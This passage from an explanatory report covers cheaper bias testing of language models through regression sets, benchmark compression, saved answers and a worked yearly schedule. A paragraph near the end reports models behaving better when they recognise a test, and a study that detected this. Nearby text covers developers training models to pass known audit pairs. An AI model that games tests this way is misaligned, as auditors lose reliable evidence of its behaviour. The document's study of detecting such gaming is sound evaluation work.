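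A regression set shows which old faults remain, but it can't show that a model has become worse overall. Suppose the flip rate rises from 0.6% to 0.9%, and 80% of the 750 old flips persist. The new release then flips on about 1,126 pairs, 600 old and 526 new. A tester who runs only the regression set sees flips fall from 750 to 600 and reports a 20% improvement, although the total has risen by half.

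A model whose answers vary between runs can appear to improve even if it hasn't changed. Some pairs enter the set only because their two answers happened to differ once, and many of those will agree the next time. The tester should run a pair several times before treating it as a known fault.

A regression set also loses most of its value when a company switches to an unrelated model. Rerunning FinMA's flips would have revealed only 9 of FinGPT's. Successive releases of one model should have far more in common, but Hadj Kacem and colleagues compared different models, so they did not measure how much.

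The solution is to add fresh pairs, drawn at random from the 124,411 that didn't flip before. The tester can then estimate

flip rate = (old flips that persist + 124,411 × share of fresh pairs that flip) / 125,161

In the example, 3,700 fresh pairs would contain about 16 flips. Together with the 600 old flips, they give an estimate of 0.9%, with a margin of about 0.21 percentage points. A purely random sample of the same total size, 4,450 pairs, would have a margin of about 0.28 points and would contain about 40 flips instead of 616.

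Saved answers also let the tester compare two releases by running only the new one, since the old release's answers to every pair are already recorded. This works only if the prompt and settings are the same as before.

### Choosing tests from past answers

Researchers who measure what models can do have gone further and used past answers to shrink their tests, which they call benchmark compression. They did this early on with HELM, a large collection of tests from Stanford that cost about $100,000 to run on 30 models. According to Hugging Face, researchers found they could cut the computation 100- to 200-fold and still rank the models in nearly the same order. Their procedure, Flash-HELM, tests every model with little computation and then tests only the best ones thoroughly.

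*tinyBenchmarks* (2024) reduced a benchmark of 14,000 multiple-choice questions to 100, with an error of about 2%. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026), which reran the method on other data, describes how it selects the questions:

1. Record which questions each past model answered correctly.
2. Divide the questions into 100 groups, so that models tend to get the same questions in a group right or wrong.
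3. Keep the most typical question in each group, called an anchor.
4. Weight each anchor by the share of all questions in its group.

If a group contains 280 of the 14,000 questions, its anchor counts for 2% of the score. A new model answers only the 100 anchors. The method also fits a statistical model to the past answers, which helps predict how the new model would do on the questions it skips.

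A small test can still be expensive if the tester first has to collect the past answers. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on compression, give the full cost of testing K models as

total cost = build + refresh + run₁ + run₂ + … + run_K

"Build" is the cost of choosing the tests, including any campaigns conducted for that purpose. "Refresh" is the cost of updating that choice as models change. Each "run" includes calling the new model, calculating its score, and testing further if the result is unclear.

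A developer could build a compressed bias test from exhaustive campaigns on ten old versions, refresh it with one more campaign, and then test 24 new versions with 2% of the usual calls. The table compares this approach with the alternatives on the financial corpus.

| Method | Build | Refresh | 24 runs | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive every time | 0 | 0 | 3,411,000 | 3,411,000 |
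| Compressed, with no past answers | 1,421,000 | 142,000 | 68,000 | 1,632,000 |
| Compressed, with ten old campaigns on file | 0 | 142,000 | 68,000 | 210,000 |
| Random sample of the same size | 0 | 0 | 68,000 | 68,000 |

Compression saves about half the model calls if the developer has to start from nothing, and 94% if the old test campaigns already exist. A random sample takes even less work, so compression is worth the extra work only if it gives noticeably better results.

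Choosing tests based on earlier models' results often doesn't beat random sampling. Ling and colleagues conclude that random sampling can remain competitive when new models differ greatly from the old ones. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) also finds that random subsets often work well, but that the result varies with which questions the tester draws. The reduction in testing is also smaller for agents, where the best method Hugging Face found cuts the number of tasks only 2- to 3.5-fold.

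### Would a compressed test find rare flips?

Most compression methods are designed to reproduce a model's score or its rank among other models. A test can reproduce both accurately and still miss nearly every flip. Suppose three models flip on 0.6%, 3% and 6% of the financial pairs. In a random sample of 500 pairs, they would flip about 3, 15 and 30 times, so the tester would almost always rank them correctly. But the sample would contain only about 3 of the first model's 750 flips.

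The methods that choose tests more cleverly may do worse, because they favour questions that separate the models. Many use item response theory, which psychologists developed for school examinations. Applied to bias, its usual form would be

P(no flip) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ describes how resistant the model is to flipping, b is the difficulty of the pair, and a describes how sharply the pair separates resistant models from the others. The information a pair provides about θ is

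information = a² × P × (1 − P)

For a given a, a pair provides the most information when the model has an even chance of flipping on it. A pair with a 0.6% chance provides about one forty-second as much, so the method tests it last.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied this theory to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models, after removing every question on which all the models got the same result. This makes sense for comparing models, because such questions can't distinguish them, but it would be a serious mistake in bias testing. If each of ten past releases flipped on 0.6% of pairs, at least 94% of the pairs never flipped in any release. The method would discard all of these pairs, although every new kind of failure would have to come from among them.

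It would also discard the pairs on which every release flipped. These may be the most important, since they reveal a bias that the whole family shares. In Facchini's tests, every model that judged the original pitch gave more money to founders from elite universities. A pair that showed this every time would do little to distinguish the models.

Choosing questions this way can help with ranking, even when failures are rare. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of 1,000 hostile conversations to which 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time. Ranking the models on 51 conversations chosen to suit each one gave a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from all 1,000, compared with 0.78 for 51 random conversations. On HarmBench, another benchmark, random choice did just as well.

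Estimating the actual flip rate is harder. An error of 2 percentage points, like that of *tinyBenchmarks*, hardly matters for an exam score of 70%, but it is more than three times a flip rate of 0.6%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reproduced scores on several benchmarks using about ten questions from each, but a model with a 0.6% flip rate would usually produce no flips in ten pairs.

Estimating which questions are most informative also requires many past models. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, the 25 questions that seemed best at separating models in the first half kept only 28% to 38% of that ability in the second. A statistical correction raised this to between 68% and 76%. A bias tester with ten old releases has far less data, so their choice of questions will probably be less reliable.

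Past answers can also fail to predict results on a new kind of test. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) chose a few benchmarks from an existing collection and used their results to predict scores on a type of benchmark not used in the selection. On two collections, the chosen benchmarks predicted these scores no better than random ones. A tester who adds age to a campaign that previously covered gender and race should therefore start with a random sample of the age pairs.

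It is safer to use past answers only to raise the risky pairs' chance of selection, and then to reweight the results.

### What should a saved record contain?

Whether earlier results can be reused depends on what the tester saved. Every model Fan and colleagues tested answered the same 200 questions per benchmark, but they kept only the number of correct answers for each test, so nobody can now check which answers changed between generations. They have since changed their software to save each answer.

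*Every Eval Ever*, the shared archive that Batzner and colleagues built, held more than 200,000 results in May 2026. Each record can include who ran the test, the model, the service used to access it, the settings, what the score means, and the answers to individual questions. Such details can greatly affect scores. LLaMA 65B, for example, scored 63.7 and 48.8 on the same benchmark because testers used different testing software. The archive keeps both results and never alters a record after accepting it. Contributors correct errors through separate notices.

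The archive accepts incomplete records, and individual answers are optional. This makes it easier for people to contribute old results, but a total alone is little use for a regression set or a paired comparison. To make a mutation test reusable, a tester should save:

- both texts, the words that differ, and the version of the dictionary
- the exact prompt, the settings and the date
- the model version the tester requested and the version that answered
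- the full answer, the label taken from it, and the probabilities if the model gives them
- how the tester chose the pairs, including each pair's chance of selection
- any repeated runs or paraphrases used to measure random flips

Facchini's study shows why it matters to save the full answers. Of 248,400 answers, 251 weren't in the requested format. One model's misformatted answers were concentrated among certain kinds of founder, including those with minority names, so discarding them would have distorted the result. Facchini had saved the text, which made it possible to recover the decision from all 251.

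Hugging Face argues that using each expensive result twice would save more money than all compression methods combined. It gives no calculation, but the claim is plausible for agents, where compression saves little and a single evaluation can cost thousands of dollars. For short classification tasks, saved answers are more useful as a baseline for the next release than for avoiding the cost of calls.

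### How can reused tests mislead?

Once a developer knows which pairs an auditor will use, it can train the model to pass them. Training on swapped sentences is a reasonable way to reduce bias if the improvement extends to other sentences. The auditor can check this by comparing the model's flip rate on the known pairs with its rate on new pairs of the same kind. If the rate falls from 6% to 1% on the known pairs but stays at 6% on the new ones, about 210 known and 210 new pairs are enough to detect the difference reliably. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.6%, the auditor needs about 2,200 of each.

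A model can also avoid the behaviour that auditors usually look for without treating people more equally. Facchini cites a study by Botelho and Wang in which GPT models judged identical business pitches from different founders. The models avoided ranking women and minority founders last but were no more likely to rank them first, so an auditor who looked only at the bottom of the ranking would have called the models fair.

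The usual protection is to keep some tests secret, but Hugging Face cites a review of 17 benchmarks for agents in which 7 had no hidden tests and another 5 had hidden tests that were too similar to the public ones. Tests are also hard to keep secret when the model runs on its developer's servers, because the auditor has to send the developer every pair. Auditors should check whether the contract allows the developer to train on those requests, and replace some of the pairs each year.

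Tests can leak into training data unintentionally. The financial news that Hadj Kacem and colleagues used has been on Kaggle, a public website for datasets, since 2023. If a model has memorised the label of an original but was not trained on the mutant, it might label the two differently for reasons unrelated to demographics, raising the flip rate. If it was trained on both with the same label, it might stop flipping on them while remaining biased elsewhere, lowering the flip rate. Sentences published after the model's training ended avoid both problems.

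Familiar tests may also be easier for a model to recognise, and a model that recognises a test might behave better than it usually does. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to detect this in models they had instructed to be extra cautious on only some of the questions. They looked for unlikely combinations of answers, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. This method detected at least 80% of the cases and wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models. Models that learned to recognise a test during training might be harder to detect, since the models in this study were following a simple instruction.

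Word lists go out of date. Hadj Kacem and colleagues took their terms from a 2021 version of the Social Bias Inference Corpus, and the names people use for social groups have changed since then. Sivakumar and colleagues note that their sentences include only male and female pronouns, and only occupations from American labour statistics. Rerunning the same list every year keeps the results comparable but can't detect bias against groups missing from it. The tester should keep the old list for comparison, add new terms every year, and report the flip rate for the new terms separately, because adding terms can change the overall rate even when the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

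### A worked year

The following schedule combines these methods for a developer that tests one family of models on the financial corpus. It relies on several assumptions:

- The developer tests 20 checkpoints and 4 releases a year.
- An exhaustive run last December found a flip rate of 0.6%, or 750 flips, and the developer saved every answer.
- In later versions, 80% of those flips persist. This figure is invented and needs checking.
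- The model always gives the same answer to the same text.
- The pairs in each sample come from different originals, so every pair takes two calls.

At each checkpoint, the developer runs 500 random pairs that didn't flip in December and 100 that did. If the overall flip rate is still 0.6%, 0.12% of the first group should flip, or 0.6 pairs on average, so the developer investigates if four or more of them do. This rule has about a 6.5% chance of causing any false alarm during the year. At a single checkpoint, it would catch a tripling of the flip rate to 1.8% 89% of the time, but a doubling only about half the time. The 100 old flips show what share of the known faults persist, to within about 8 percentage points.

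The developer runs a larger test on the first three releases of the year, using all 750 old flips and 3,700 fresh pairs. The test has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.6% to 0.9%. It takes 8,900 calls, less than half of the 18,800 the same comparison would need without saved answers.

The developer does an exhaustive run on the December release. It also tests that release on 2,000 new pairs, made from recent news and kept secret until then, to see whether the model does better on the old corpus than on sentences it can't have seen.

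| Test | Times a year | Pairs each time | Calls a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | 20 | 600 | 24,000 |
| First three releases | 3 | 4,450 | 26,700 |
| December release, exhaustive | 1 | 125,161 | 142,130 |
| December release, new sentences | 1 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| **Total** | | | **196,830** |
| Exhaustive run every time | 24 | 125,161 | 3,411,120 |

The schedule uses 94% fewer calls than testing exhaustively every time. In the first year the saving is 90%, because that year includes the initial exhaustive run. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, a normal year would cost about $350 instead of $6,100. With GPT-6.2 Astra and 1,000 tokens of reasoning per call, it would cost about $8,200 instead of $142,000.

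The December run accounts for nearly three quarters of the calls, but it is the only way to find out what the other tests missed. During the year, the random checks cover at most 21,100 of the pairs that hadn't flipped, or 17%. If the flip rate has risen to 0.9%, there are 526 new flips, and the checks will have found at most about 90. Most of the rest should be isolated cases, because a fault that had affected 20 of these pairs all year would have had only a 2% chance of being missed by every check.

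The December run also tests the assumptions. The developer can take a sample of 4,450 pairs from the full results, drawn as for the other releases, and compare its estimate with the true rate. The true rate should fall within the margin about 19 times in 20, so a large miss suggests a mistake in the sampling or the software. The run also shows what share of old flips persisted. If only 50% did, instead of 80%, new flips would appear more often even if the overall rate stayed the same, and the checkpoint rule would have a 74% chance of causing at least one false alarm a year. The developer would then need to raise the threshold.

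An outside auditor testing a hosted model would have to change the checkpoint rule from the start. *Instability Floors* measured a 2.3% rate of random flips on one hosted model. At that rate, 500 pairs would produce about 11 random flips, far above the threshold of four. The auditor could rerun each flipped pair several times and count only those that flip consistently, which would add at most a few hundred calls.

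For the legal publisher's 2 million documents, even one exhaustive run a year costs $540,000 on Fable. The publisher could instead draw 100,000 pairs at random, test all of them once a year for about $6,400, and use samples of them for the smaller checks. The whole schedule would cost about $8,000 a year, compared with $13 million for 24 exhaustive runs. The yearly run would measure the flip rate precisely, but it would cover less than 1% of the possible pairs, so the publisher would miss most of the individual flips.
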